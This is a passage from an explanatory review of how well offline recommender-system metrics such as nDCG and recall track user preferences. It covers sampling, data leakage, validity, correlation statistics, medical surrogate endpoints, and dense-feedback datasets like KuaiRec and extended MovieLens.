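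Ihemelandu and Ekstrand question whether the full-catalogue score is the right target, since it comes from the same biased log. The full catalogue includes every film that wrongly counts as a failure because it is missing from the log, while a small random sample leaves most of these films out. In 500 runs of a simulation with known preferences, full-catalogue scores were much too low, and samples of 1,000 items gave scores closer to the truth. This supports sampling less than it seems to, because ranking fewer films raises every score, which would bring a low score closer to the truth even if sampling removed no bias.

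Sampling can also make popularity bias worse. Held-out films are mostly popular, while randomly picked films are mostly obscure, so a system can tell them apart by popularity alone. Ihemelandu and Ekstrand found that systems that favour popular items kept high scores under random sampling even as the sample grew. They recommend sampling popular films more often, so that popularity no longer distinguishes the held-out films from the rest.

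*Methodological and Extrinsic Challenges in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (Liu, 2025), the largest comparison, tested 52 recommenders on three datasets. Rankings based on larger samples of items agreed better with rankings based on the full catalogue, but samples of 100 or fewer usually produced fewer ties between recommenders. Small samples also gave steadier rankings when Liu removed test ratings in a way that exaggerated popularity bias. These results don't show which ranking users would agree with. Parajuli and colleagues have since tested that question with dense feedback.

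### Training on the future

How a researcher splits the log also matters. A common way to test systems that predict a person's next choice is to hold out each user's last record and train on everything else. Because those last records fall on different dates, the training data can include other users' records from after the choice being predicted.

Liu compared this split with one that uses a single cut-off date for everyone, testing nine models on four datasets. With the single date, scores fell by 16.5% to 90.0%. Part of the fall could come from having less training data, so Liu also cut the leaky split's training set to the same size. On one set of film ratings, nDCG@10 still fell by 88.9%, but on Steam data the fall shrank from 16.5% to 2.6%. The two splits also test different people, because only users who come back after the cut-off date have a next choice to predict.

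The models' ranking also changed. On the Steam data, the model that was worst with the leaky split was the best with the single date. On most of the datasets, a general recommender that ignores the order of a person's choices beat every model designed to use that order, at least on nDCG.

Data leakage can lower scores as well as raise them. *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation* (2020) found that models trained on future data recommended items that did not exist at the time of the test. Such an item can't be a match but still takes up a place on the list, so the score understates what the model could do. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score therefore can't correct for a leak.

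Kasalický and colleagues tested whether accounting for time and popularity in logged data would help a company choose a recommender. They ran five versions of a recommender on each of five live services, including a pet store and a video streaming platform, and measured clicks for 18 days. Ordinary recall picked the version with the best click rate 12.86% of the time, less than the 20% expected from choosing at random. When they used only each user's earlier records to predict a later one, and gave somewhat less credit for matches on popular items, recall picked the best version 34.29% of the time. Increasing the popularity penalty further did not keep improving this result. The improvement may be smaller elsewhere, since they tested only five services and chose the penalty that did best on them.

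### Leaving out inactive users

Many datasets include only users and items with a minimum number of records. One film dataset that Tian and Ekstrand used includes only users with at least 20 ratings, and their Amazon music data includes only users and albums with at least five. This filtering makes the data denser and easier to learn from. But Parajuli and colleagues warn that it can remove a large share of users and make results look better, because the algorithms do worse on the users it removes.

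Filtering can also change which system scores higher. Suppose 20% of a service's users are active and 80% are not. One system has a recall of 0.40 for active users and 0.05 for the rest, while another has 0.30 and 0.10. Across all users, the second system has the higher average recall, 0.14 against 0.12. If the researcher keeps only the active users, the first system scores higher, 0.40 against 0.30. A service that mainly wants to keep its new customers would then choose the wrong system.

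### Inconsistent ratings

Logged ratings are also not fully reliable. In a 2009 study, Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver asked people to rate the same films more than once. The root mean squared difference between a person's ratings of the same film ranged from 0.557 to 0.816 stars. This inconsistency limits measured accuracy, and Herlocker and colleagues had called that limit the "magic barrier" in 2004.

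We can estimate where the barrier lies by assuming that each rating is a person's settled opinion plus a random error. The difference between two ratings contains two such errors, so its typical size is √2 times that of a single error. Dividing the typical difference by √2 gives an error of about 0.39 to 0.58 stars per rating. A system that predicted everyone's settled opinion exactly would still have an RMSE in that range. The Netflix Prize target was an RMSE of about 0.86, so if Netflix's customers were similarly consistent, the contestants had not yet reached the barrier.

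Random errors in users' ratings make improvements look smaller, but on their own they don't favour one system over another. Squared errors add up, so if ratings are off by 0.5 stars, a system that misses people's settled opinions by 0.6 stars has a measured RMSE of √(0.36 + 0.25) = 0.78. A system that misses by 0.3 stars gets √(0.09 + 0.25) = 0.58. Its true error is half as large, but its measured error is only a quarter lower. Match-based scores have a similar problem if they count only films rated 4.5 stars or more, because a user who gives a film 4.5 stars one week and 4 the next changes whether it counts as a match.

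But the errors may not be purely random. Liu cites an early experiment in which the interface's design influenced people's opinions of the items. If a service displays its own predicted rating and people adjust theirs towards it, the log will make the old system's predictions look more accurate than they were.

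## What evidence would show that a metric tracks user preferences?

Suppose a film service wants to claim that nDCG@10 tracks its members' satisfaction. Flaws in logged data are a reason to doubt this, but a flawed score can still rank recommenders correctly, so the service has to test the claim.

A validation study first names the construct, which is the thing being measured that can't be observed directly. "How satisfied members are with the films they watched this week" is specific enough to test, whereas "preference" could mean at least five things. The study then chooses a reference measure, a more trusted measurement of the same construct, such as a survey the morning after. It runs several recommenders, collects the metric and the reference measure for each, computes how well the two agree, and states where the result applies. A result from films and one service's members may not hold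 for songs, or for a kind of recommender that wasn't tested.

The reference measure also needs evidence, because a survey answer is not the same as satisfaction. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), which applies social science methods to computer systems, treats validity as a matter of degree.

### Four kinds of validity

Content validity is the extent to which a metric covers every relevant aspect of the construct. Suppose the construct is a member's satisfaction with a whole list of ten films. A list of ten sequels from one series gets a perfect Precision@10 if she has watched them all, even if she would have liked some variety. We can see this gap from the formula, without collecting any data.

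Convergent validity is agreement between two measurements meant to capture the same thing. If nDCG@10 ranks eight recommenders in nearly the same order as the satisfaction survey, that is evidence that both are valid. *Measurement and Fairness* adds the condition that the other measurement must already have been validated. Recall and nDCG from the same log will usually agree, so their agreement is little evidence that either tracks satisfaction.

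Predictive validity is a metric's ability to forecast an important later outcome that is not part of the metric. For example, nDCG@10 in March might forecast how many members say in September that they are glad they subscribed. This differs from predicting held-out data, which is the same kind of data the system learned from. A system can predict held-out plays accurately even if plays are unrelated to whether people are glad they subscribed.

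Discriminant validity means that a metric does not track other things more closely than it should. The service could compare nDCG@10 with the average popularity of the films each recommender suggests. Some correlation is reasonable, because popular films are often good. But if popularity correlates at 0.9 with nDCG@10 and only 0.3 with satisfaction, nDCG@10 is largely measuring popularity.

A proxy used in American healthcare failed this kind of test. Several models chose patients for extra help by predicting the cost of their future care, on the assumption that sicker patients need more expensive care. According to *Measurement and Fairness*, only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black, although Black Americans have worse health on average. Black patients had less access to care, so their care had cost less than that of white patients with the same needs. More accurate cost predictions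 would not have corrected this. Exposure bias causes a similar problem for metrics that rely on recorded plays.

### Items, users and systems

A metric can agree with the reference measure across items, users or systems. Agreement across items means that a member tends to prefer the films that the metric scores higher for her. Agreement across users means that members with higher scores are more satisfied. Agreement across systems means that recommenders with higher average scores have more satisfied members. A company needs this last kind of agreement to choose between two versions of its recommender.

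Agreement at one level does not guarantee agreement at another. In this invented example, three members try an old and a new version of a recommender and rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

| Member | Recall, old | Satisfaction, old | Recall, new | Satisfaction, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional viewer | 0.10 | 3.0 | 0.15 | 2.8 |
| Regular viewer | 0.20 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 3.3 |
| Film enthusiast | 0.40 | 4.5 | 0.45 | 4.3 |
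| Average | 0.23 | 3.7 | 0.28 | 3.5 |

Within each version, the correlation between recall and satisfaction across users is 1. The enthusiast has the highest recall and satisfaction because her tastes are easier to predict and she enjoys films more. But the new version raises everyone's recall and lowers everyone's satisfaction, so a company that relied on this correlation would launch the worse version.

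A metric can also be useful for comparing systems even when one person's score is mostly noise. If a user has two held-out films, recall can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so it is a very rough measure of how well the recommendations suited her. But if individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 10,000 members has a standard error of 0.003, which is small enough to detect small differences between systems.

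BLEU scores a machine translation by counting the word sequences it shares with a human one. For translation into English, *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) gives BLEU a correlation with human judgements above 0.9 across systems but below 0.5 across individual segments of text. By contrast, *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018), which covers text that computers generate from data, found that all the correlations with human judgements were significant across sentences but only one was significant across systems. Part of the reason is that there are many more sentences than systems, which makes it easier for a sentence-level correlation to reach significance.

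### Separating systems is not enough

Discriminative power is the share of pairs of systems between which a metric finds a statistically significant difference. Researchers want it to be high because a metric that gives every system the same score can't help them choose between systems. But *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) and *Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation* both list the ability to separate systems as a different property from validity. A metric can separate systems without being valid. Given enough recommendations, the average length of the recommended films' titles would differ significantly between almost any two systems, but it wouldn't measure which system users prefer.

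Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, found a less obvious case in Amazon's product search, where discriminative power favored the version of nDCG@10 that was worse at predicting which system would sell more products. One version gave credit for products that customers bought after a search, and the other gave credit according to each product's estimated probability of purchase. The probability version separated slightly more pairs of systems, 99.4% against 99.0%. But in live experiments comparing 114 pairs, it picked the system that sold more products only 73% of the time, compared with 94% for the version that used purchases.

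### Statistics of agreement

Suppose the film service tests five recommenders, one of which picks films at random.

| Recommender | nDCG@10 | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| A | 0.30 | 3.8 |
| B | 0.31 | 3.7 |
| C | 0.32 | 3.6 |
| D | 0.33 | 3.5 |

Pearson's correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² Σ(y − ȳ)²)

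Here x is the metric, y is the reference measure, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. For these five recommenders, r is 0.97, which looks excellent.

Spearman's correlation does the same calculation on ranks. If there are no ties, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a system's two ranks and n is the number of systems. The squared differences add up to 20, so ρ is 0.

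Kendall's tau looks at every pair of systems. A pair is concordant if both measurements favour the same system and discordant if they favour different ones. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

The random recommender ranks below the other four on both measurements, which gives four concordant pairs. The remaining six pairs are discordant, so τ = (4 − 6) / 10 = −0.2.

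Pairwise agreement is the share of concordant pairs, here 40%. It is the easiest of the four to interpret, because guessing would get 50%. Without ties it equals (1 + τ) / 2, so a τ of 0.6 means that the metric orders 80% of pairs correctly.

The high Pearson correlation comes entirely from the random recommender. Anyone choosing among A, B, C and D would do better to pick the system with the lowest nDCG@10. Tau and pairwise agreement show this, but they count every pair equally, whether the two systems are nearly tied or far apart.

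Ties need a small adjustment. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, use a version called tau-b:

τ = (C − D) / √((C + D + T)(C + D + U))

T is the number of pairs tied only on the metric, and U is the number tied only on the reference measure. The simple conversion between tau and pairwise agreement no longer holds.

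### How many systems are enough?

Eight recommenders sound like a reasonable number to test, and they give 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. But even if the metric has nothing to do with satisfaction, tau will rarely be exactly 0. Its standard error under no association is

√(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)))

which is about 0.29 for eight systems. By the usual 5% standard, tau would have to exceed 1.96 × 0.29, or 0.57. This formula is an approximation, and an exact count of the possible orderings raises the threshold to 0.64, which means getting 23 of the 28 pairs right. Tau must therefore pass roughly 0.6 before we can distinguish it from chance. A metric that gets 21 pairs right has a tau of 0.5, and an unrelated metric would land at least that far from 0 about 11% of the time.

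Researchers often give pairwise agreement with a Wilson interval, which always stays between 0 and 1. For an observed share p out of m pairs, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2m ± z√(p(1 − p)/m + z²/4m²)) / (1 + z²/m), with z = 1.96

For 21 of 28 pairs, the Wilson formula gives an interval of 57% to 87%. This excludes 50%, so it seems to contradict the test on tau, but the formula treats the pairs as separate experiments. They come from only eight systems, each of which appears in seven pairs. If the survey happened to overrate one recommender, the error could affect all seven of its pairs. Wang and colleagues had less of this problem because their 114 pairs came from 113 different models. Their interval for the better version of nDCG@10 was 88% to 97%.

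Testing more systems lowers the threshold. With 20 systems, the standard error of tau falls to 0.16 and the threshold to about 0.32. With 45, the threshold is about 0.20, but a metric with a tau of 0.20 would still order only 60% of pairs correctly. Passing the threshold shows some association, which may be too weak to be useful.

*A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) points out that an observed correlation is only an estimate of the true one, so it needs a confidence interval. A common way to get one is bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data with replacement and recomputes the correlation each time. The interval can be very wide. Deutsch and colleagues tested ROUGE-2, which scores a computer's summary by the pairs of words it shares with a human summary. With 16 systems and human ratings for 100 articles, the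 95% interval ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so ROUGE-2 could have been either useless or very good.

Correlations are even less stable with four systems. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) ranked German–English translation systems by human ratings. BLEU's correlation with those ratings was 1 across the systems ranked second to fifth, but −1 across the top four, although the two groups had three systems in common.

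### The noise ceiling

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that reflects real differences rather than random error. One sign of low reliability is that repeating the measurement gives a very different result when nothing has changed. *Measurement and Fairness* describes a New York teacher whose score from a statistical model of teaching effectiveness went from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next.

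Random error makes two measurements agree less than the things they measure. It increases the spread of each measurement, which is in the denominator of Pearson's formula, but on average it adds nothing to the numerator. The result is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of metric × reliability of reference)

If a survey has a reliability of 0.6 and nDCG@10 has a reliability of 0.9, we should expect a correlation of at most √(0.6 × 0.9), or about 0.73, even if both measure the same thing. An observed correlation of 0.65 would then be close to that maximum and would suggest a true correlation of about 0.88.

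Surveying more people raises the ceiling. If the survey's random error comes from which members happened to answer, doubling the number who answer raises the survey's reliability from 0.6 to 0.75 and the ceiling to 0.82.

Deutsch and colleagues measured the noise in automatic scores and human ratings by ranking summarisation systems on two random sets of articles and comparing the rankings. For an automatic metric, the two rankings typically had a rank correlation (tau) of 0.6 to 0.8 with about 100 articles, and were almost identical with all 11,490. For human ratings, the correlation reached at most 0.80 to 0.85, because people had rated only 100 summaries per system. Researchers can therefore cheaply remove most of the noise in automatic scores by scoring more articles, but they have to pay for more ratings to reduce the noise in human judgements.

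The correction applies to Pearson's correlation, not to tau, and dividing by a poorly estimated reliability can produce an estimate of the true correlation above 1. It also assumes that the errors in the two measurements are independent. If members rate individual films and the whole service on the same evening, a good mood will raise both ratings, and the observed correlation may be too high rather than too low.

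### How a high correlation can mislead

The most common mistake is to compare very good systems with very bad ones. Mathur and colleagues examined 22 English–German translation systems, two of which were far worse than the rest. Without those two, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.92 to −0.01 for the metric YiSi-2 and from 0.97 to 0.81 for BLEU. Adding a random recommender to a validation study can inflate a metric's correlation with user preferences in the same way.

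Researchers mostly use metrics to compare systems that perform similarly. Deutsch and colleagues surveyed recent summarisation papers and found an average reported improvement of 0.5 points on ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words. For pairs of systems that differed by less than that, their best estimate was that ROUGE-1 had almost no correlation with human ratings. Noise in the human ratings may explain part of this, since noise matters more when systems are close. Either way, there was no good evidence that a half-point gain meant a better summary.

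Near-copies of one model also make a study look larger than it is. Parajuli and colleagues tested 45 recommenders, using different settings of 14 algorithms. Varying the training data brought the total to 97 on their film dataset. If all 97 were independent, a tau of about 0.14 would be distinguishable from chance. If the versions of each algorithm behaved identically, there would be only 14 distinct systems and the threshold would be 0.39. The right threshold is probably somewhere in between. A researcher can allow for this by bootstrapping whole algorithms, so that all versions of an algorithm enter or leave the sample together.

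A reference measure may also share the metric's bias. Suppose the film service surveys members only about films they have watched. Neither the survey nor the log covers films that the old recommender never showed, so the two can agree closely while both undervalue a system that finds unfamiliar films. *Measurement and Fairness* gives a similar example from criminal justice. A risk score that treats arrests as a record of crime would probably agree with other scores that do the same, but this agreement would be falsely reassuring because some arrests are mistaken and many crimes lead to no arrest. Parajuli and colleagues warn that their own reference measure for films may favour popular ones, because participants judged films that existing algorithms had recommended. Asking people about some randomly chosen films would reduce this bias.

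A researcher who tries enough metrics will find one that agrees with the reference by luck. With eight systems, an unrelated metric has about a 1.6% chance of reaching a tau of 0.64. If a researcher tries 20 unrelated metrics that are also independent of each other, the chance that at least one reaches 0.64 is about 27%. Choosing the metric on one set of systems and testing it on another guards against this.

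### What medicine requires of a substitute

Medical researchers have the same problem when the outcome they care about takes years to observe. A trial may instead measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard for surrogates. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, describes the standard as requiring that a test for whether a treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test for whether it affects the true outcome.

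To adapt Prentice's criteria to a recommender, let Z be the version a member receives, S her number of clicks and T her satisfaction.

- P(T | S) ≠ P(T). Clicks carry information about satisfaction.
- P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S). Once we know how much she clicked, knowing which version she had tells us nothing more about her satisfaction.
- A version that changes clicks also changes average satisfaction.

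The middle condition is very hard to meet. Suppose a new version of a news app attracts clicks with alarming headlines. A reader using the new version and a reader using the old one may each click five times, but the one who sees the alarming headlines is less satisfied, so the version still affects satisfaction after we account for clicks. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, write that the criteria remain important as concepts but have not led to convincing claims that a surrogate works.

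Researchers now commonly check whether patients who do well on a surrogate also do well on the true outcome, and whether treatments that improve the surrogate also improve the true outcome. The second check needs several randomised trials, each giving one point on a graph of the treatment's effect on the surrogate against its effect on the true outcome.

A breast cancer surrogate passed the first check, across patients, but failed the second, across trials. Some patients given drugs before surgery have no invasive cancer left by the time of the operation. Buyse and colleagues describe an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients, in which patients with this response had less than half the rate of relapse, death and similar events (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But across the trials, a drug's effect on the response explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on those events (95% interval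 0% to 25%). Critics noted that there were only 12 trials and that their treatments differed widely. Buyse and colleagues reply that, whatever the limits of the trial data, a strong correlation across patients could not substitute for evidence across trials.

One explanation is that patients with less dangerous cancers do well on both measures whichever drug they receive. The equivalent for a recommender is the film enthusiasts in the earlier example, who had high recall and high satisfaction with both versions. A drug may also affect survival through side effects or other routes that the surrogate does not capture. And doctors may give stronger treatment to patients who do not respond, which narrows the survival gap between a better and a worse drug.

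Some surrogates do pass both checks. In a different group of breast cancer patients, Buyse and colleagues found that a treatment's effect on survival without disease explained 85% of the variation in its effect on overall survival. For a recommender, the equivalent evidence would be a set of A/B tests in which changes in nDCG predict changes in satisfaction.

Germany's institute for assessing medical treatments counts a correlation of 0.7 or below between a treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the final outcome as weak evidence, and 0.85 or above as strong evidence (*End Point Surrogacy in First-Line Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia*). If the effects are normally distributed, these cut-offs correspond to ordering about 75% and 82% of pairs correctly. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*,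 cite a review of cancer trials in which 52% of surrogates were in the weak range and 23% in the strong range.

A surrogate can also stop working when circumstances change. In advanced bowel cancer, a drug's effect on the time before the disease worsened once explained 98% of the variation in its effect on survival. In a later analysis, after more treatments had become available for patients whose disease had worsened, it explained only 46%. A company that validated nDCG on feature films five years ago should check it again before using it for short videos, and again once its engineers start optimising for it.

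### What a paper should report

Medical papers have often left out the evidence for their surrogates. Manyara and colleagues cite an analysis of trials from 2005 and 2006 in which only 37 of the 109 that relied mainly on a surrogate discussed whether it was valid. Their own checklist asks researchers to name both the surrogate and the outcome it replaces, and to give the evidence that the surrogate is valid in that setting. A paper claiming that a recommendation metric tracks what users prefer should report:

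- which kind of preference it means, and what decision the metric is supposed to inform
- the reference measure, the evidence for its validity and reliability, and any bias it may share with the metric
- how many systems and users it tested, how it chose them, and which systems are versions of the same algorithm
- agreement at the level of the decision, with an interval that allows for overlapping pairs and near-copies
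- agreement among systems with similar scores, and the smallest difference in the metric that reliably predicts a real improvement
- how many metrics it tried, and whether it confirmed the best one on new systems
- for claims about the effects of changes, results from several live experiments that measured both the metric and the outcome
- the items, users and kinds of recommender to which the result applies

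## Do match-based scores agree with fuller feedback from users?

Researchers can check a match-based score by collecting the reactions missing from the log. They call the result dense feedback, meaning that users have reacted to all or most of a set of items, not only those they happened to encounter. Researchers can then score the same recommenders on both ordinary held-out data and dense feedback, and compare the two rankings. Dense feedback is expensive to collect, so only a few datasets have it, and each is incomplete in some way.

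### How researchers fill the gaps

The most complete dataset comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese app for short videos. For *KuaiRec*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2022) chose 1,411 users who had already watched many of the same 3,327 videos. Over 15 days, they inserted the videos each user had not yet seen into that user's feed. The resulting table covers 99.6% of the possible user-video pairs. The rest are missing because some users had blocked certain creators.

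Users of the app rarely press "like", so the main signal is the watch ratio, the time someone spent on a video divided by its length. Gao and colleagues count a video as liked if the ratio is above 2. This measures engagement rather than opinion. A ten-second clip is easier to watch twice than a five-minute one, and people sometimes replay a video because it confused them. Gao and colleagues also admit that selecting for overlap favours popular videos.

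With a nearly full table, they could test how missing data affects a ranking. They revealed between 10% and 90% of the table and used that part to simulate users for eight recommenders, half of which can ask questions before recommending. When the revealed pairs were a random sample, a recommender's rank by success rate differed from its rank with the full table in 28 of 72 cases. When popular videos were more likely to be revealed, the number rose to 41. Filling in the hidden reactions with a statistical model barely helped, lowering the counts to 26 and 38.

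A second dataset extends MovieLens, a large collection of ratings from a film website. Smucker and Chamani (2025), in *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives*, used pooling, a method from search engine research. For each of 51 members of the site, they ran 22 recommenders, merged at least the top 50 films from each list, and asked the member to judge every film in the pool. Each pool held about 612 films the member had not rated on the site. Members spent roughly 20 seconds on each film and saw a poster, a plot summary and details such as the cast. They said how interested they were in watching the film, whether they knew it, and what rating they gave it or expected to give it.

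These judgements cover only about 2% of the 31,272 films in the catalogue. They are concentrated near the top of the 22 recommenders' lists, so a good film that none of the recommenders ranked highly counts as a miss. Smucker and Chamani also removed films with fewer than ten ratings at the start. The participants had rated unusually many films, with a median of 849 compared with 102 in a sample of other members. Their interest in a film is also only a prediction that they would like it, and they may find they were wrong after watching it.

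Two older datasets use random items instead. For the Yahoo music data, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues asked listeners to rate ten random songs and gave them a 30-second clip of each (*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, 2012). Ratings of four or five stars were many times rarer for these songs than for songs the same people had chosen to rate. For the Coat dataset, Schnabel and colleagues asked 290 paid online workers to find the coat they most wanted to buy in a mock shop of 300. The workers then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones.

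Random selection removes exposure bias from the test ratings but leaves very few of them. Each listener rated only 1% of the songs (10 of 1,000), so a list of ten recommended songs would contain, on average, 0.1 songs that the listener had rated. This makes the data better suited to checking predicted ratings than short lists. The random songs also came only from those with at least 500 existing ratings, so obscure music is missing. The coat shoppers were not spending their own money, and they had already rated some of the random coats. *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction* (2026) removed these repeats for 200 of the shoppers, which left 2,960 of 3,200 test ratings.

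### Comparing the two rankings

Parajuli and colleagues used KuaiRec and the extended MovieLens data to test how well ordinary offline tests agree with dense feedback. They started with 45 recommenders, ranging from a list of popular items to several kinds of matrix factorisation, which describes each user and item by a short list of learned numbers. Some recommenders learn only from whether a person liked an item, so they also varied the minimum rating or watch ratio for an item to enter the training data. This gave 97 configurations for MovieLens and 123 for KuaiRec.

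The researchers tested each configuration in two ways, both using nDCG. In the sparse test, they held out part of the ordinary data. For MovieLens they used a single cut-off date, and for KuaiRec they held out five random records per user in each of five rounds. In the dense test, they trained on all of the ordinary data and scored the recommendations against the film judgements or the nearly full video table.

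They ran the sparse test in 27 versions, which combined three options for each of three choices:

- the items to rank: every item the user had not seen, a random 1,000, or 1,000 chosen with popular items more likely
- the length of the list: 10, 20 or 100
- what counted as a match: a low threshold, a high threshold, or a graded scale.

The table shows the lowest and highest Kendall's tau across the 27 versions for some of the dense tests. The last column converts tau into the share of configuration pairs that both tests rank in the same order, ignoring ties.

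| Dense test | Tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, "interested", top 10 | −0.02 to 0.12 | 49% to 56% |
| MovieLens, "very interested", top 10 | 0.17 to 0.29 | 59% to 65% |
| MovieLens, "very interested", top 100 | 0.18 to 0.43 | 59% to 72% |
| KuaiRec, watched at least 85%, top 10 | −0.46 to −0.17 | 27% to 42% |
| KuaiRec, watched twice, top 10 | −0.55 to −0.19 | 23% to 41% |
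| KuaiRec, watched twice, top 100 | −0.59 to −0.21 | 21% to 40% |

Parajuli and colleagues consider the second row the most practical target, because it rewards putting films that people really want to watch into a short list. The best sparse test got 65% of the pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing. Even 65% is a slight overestimate, because it is the best of 27 attempts. The 95% interval for that test's tau runs from 0.14 to 0.41, and it may be too narrow if the calculation treats near-copies of the same algorithm as independent.

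No version of the sparse test was best in every case. For short lists of films, sampling popular films more often gave the highest tau, 0.29 compared with 0.26 for the full catalogue. For long lists, the same sampling gave 0.18, while the full catalogue gave 0.43. The full catalogue did at least as well as a plain random sample in most film comparisons, which supports Krichene and Rendle's advice to rank every item. Parajuli and colleagues have a stronger basis for this advice because they did not have to assume that the full-catalogue score was correct.

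A researcher can still pick a good system using a test with a low tau. The sparse test that agreed best with the short-list judgements ranked a configuration of fsSLIM first. fsSLIM scores items by their learned similarity to a person's past choices. That configuration came third out of 97 on the dense test, with an nDCG@10 of 0.242. The best configuration on the dense test, a form of matrix factorisation called BiasedSVD, scored 0.323, but the same sparse test ranked it 40th, and none of the 27 versions of the sparse test ranked it higher than 23rd. A researcher who trusted the sparse test would have chosen a good recommender, but one that scored a quarter lower than the best.

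On KuaiRec, tau was negative for every version of the sparse test and every dense target, so reversing the sparse ranking would have matched the dense ranking better. On the dense test for videos watched twice, two versions of BiasedSVD came first and second, and a very simple recommender that relies on each video's average watch ratio came third. In one of the sparse tests that disagreed least with the dense results, these three had nDCG scores of 0.001 or less and ranked between 32nd and 44th.

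### Why might KuaiRec reverse the ranking?

The smaller number of users in KuaiRec would add random noise, but noise pulls tau towards zero, so it can't by itself explain values as low as −0.59. Something systematic must differ between the two tests, but Parajuli and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

Recommenders designed for star ratings had to treat the watch ratio as a rating, which Parajuli and colleagues suggest may have hurt them in the sparse test. But some of these recommenders did best on the dense test after training on the same watch ratios, so they must have learned something useful. BiasedSVD also did much worse on the sparse test for MovieLens, where the ratings are real.

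A more likely explanation is that, because of exposure bias, the sparse test partly measures how well a recommender has learned what the app tends to show. In the dense table, everyone has seen nearly everything, so a recommender only has to predict how long they watched. This favours recommenders trained to predict watch time, which might not do so well if the reference measure were a satisfaction survey.

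KuaiRec's training data may make this worse. To keep the test separate, Gao and colleagues removed every user-video pair in the dense table from the larger dataset used for training, so the training data has no record of any of the 1,411 users watching any of the 3,327 videos. A recommender could learn from this gap that these users don't watch these videos. That would help it on the sparse test, where the held-out records have the same gap, but not on the dense test. Ordinary logs don't have a gap like this, so sparse tests elsewhere may be less misleading than they are on KuaiRec.

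The way the data was split may also account for some of the reversal. Parajuli and colleagues had to split the KuaiRec records at random because the records are not in a usable time order. Liu compared data splits and found that changing the split can move a model from last place to first.

For MovieLens, Parajuli and colleagues worry that pooling and removing rarely rated films made the agreement too high by favouring popular films, as the log does. However, the judgements favoured popular films less than the log did. When Smucker and Chamani compared 22 recommenders, the list of most-rated films ranked 11th on the 51 participants' own held-out ratings but 19th on their judgements.

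The measured agreement may also be too low, because the sparse and dense tests on MovieLens involved different people. Smucker and Chamani found that replacing their 51 enthusiasts with 10,000 other members, while keeping the same kind of held-out test, reduced tau to 0.79. When they kept the same people and changed only the source of the feedback, the top four recommenders stayed in the same order. Apart from the popular list, the recommenders moved by an average of 2.2 places. This is much better agreement than Parajuli and colleagues found, but it comes from lists of 100 films, and half of the 22 recommenders were versions of one approach, which predicts from similar users or similar items.

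### What people think of whole lists

User studies can show what people think of a list as a whole, which judgements of single films can't. Several older ones compared people's opinions with offline accuracy. In *Contrasting offline and online results when evaluating recommendation algorithms*, Stella, Rossetti and Zanker (2016) had about 100 participants rate films and then assess the top five recommendations from each of four algorithms. The ranking by offline accuracy clearly contradicted the ranking by participants' assessments. A difference between groups of people can't explain this, because both rankings came from the same participants.

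In *Offline Performance vs. Subjective Quality Experience*, Jannach and Lerche (2017) tested several video game recommenders on data about which games 5,184 people owned on Steam. They then showed 97 new participants four lists of six games, each from a different recommender, and asked them to rank the lists. First place earned four points and last place one, so an average list would total about 243 points.

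| Recommender | Precision@10, offline | Points from participants |
|---|---|---|
| GBPR (learns from groups of people who bought the same games) | 0.206 | 239 |
| Mix of GBPR and similar tags | 0.189 | 252 |
| BPR++ (learns from ownership and tags, with less weight on popularity) | 0.166 | 224 |
| SimilarGames (imitates Steam's "more like this" lists) | 0.092 | 255 |

SimilarGames had less than half the precision of GBPR and was slightly less accurate than recommending the bestsellers to everyone, yet it got the most points. Its lead over BPR++ was statistically significant, but its leads over the other two were not. Participants also rated how well each list matched their preferences, and all four lists averaged between 3.5 and 4 out of 7, with no significant differences. With 97 participants, the study found no significant difference in opinion between SimilarGames and GBPR despite the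 large difference in precision, so it does not show that people preferred SimilarGames.

One weakness of the comparison is that Jannach and Lerche could not retrain their models for each new participant. Instead, they showed each participant the recommendations for the most similar person in their data, which made all the lists less accurate. They checked that this left the models' offline ranking unchanged, but it may have made the lists harder for participants to tell apart. An earlier comparison they describe, by Cremonesi and colleagues in 2011, also found significant differences in offline accuracy but none in overall satisfaction.

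Offline tests match users' preferences better when the differences between algorithms are large. *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms* (Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues, 2015) studied MovieLens members who could switch between algorithms. Matrix factorisation was the most common final choice, closely followed by an algorithm based on similar items. Far fewer members chose a non-personalised list that ranked films by average rating. This fits the usual offline result that personalised recommendations are more accurate. But the measured differences between the lists did not directly predict which algorithm a person would choose.

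### Familiar films and new ones

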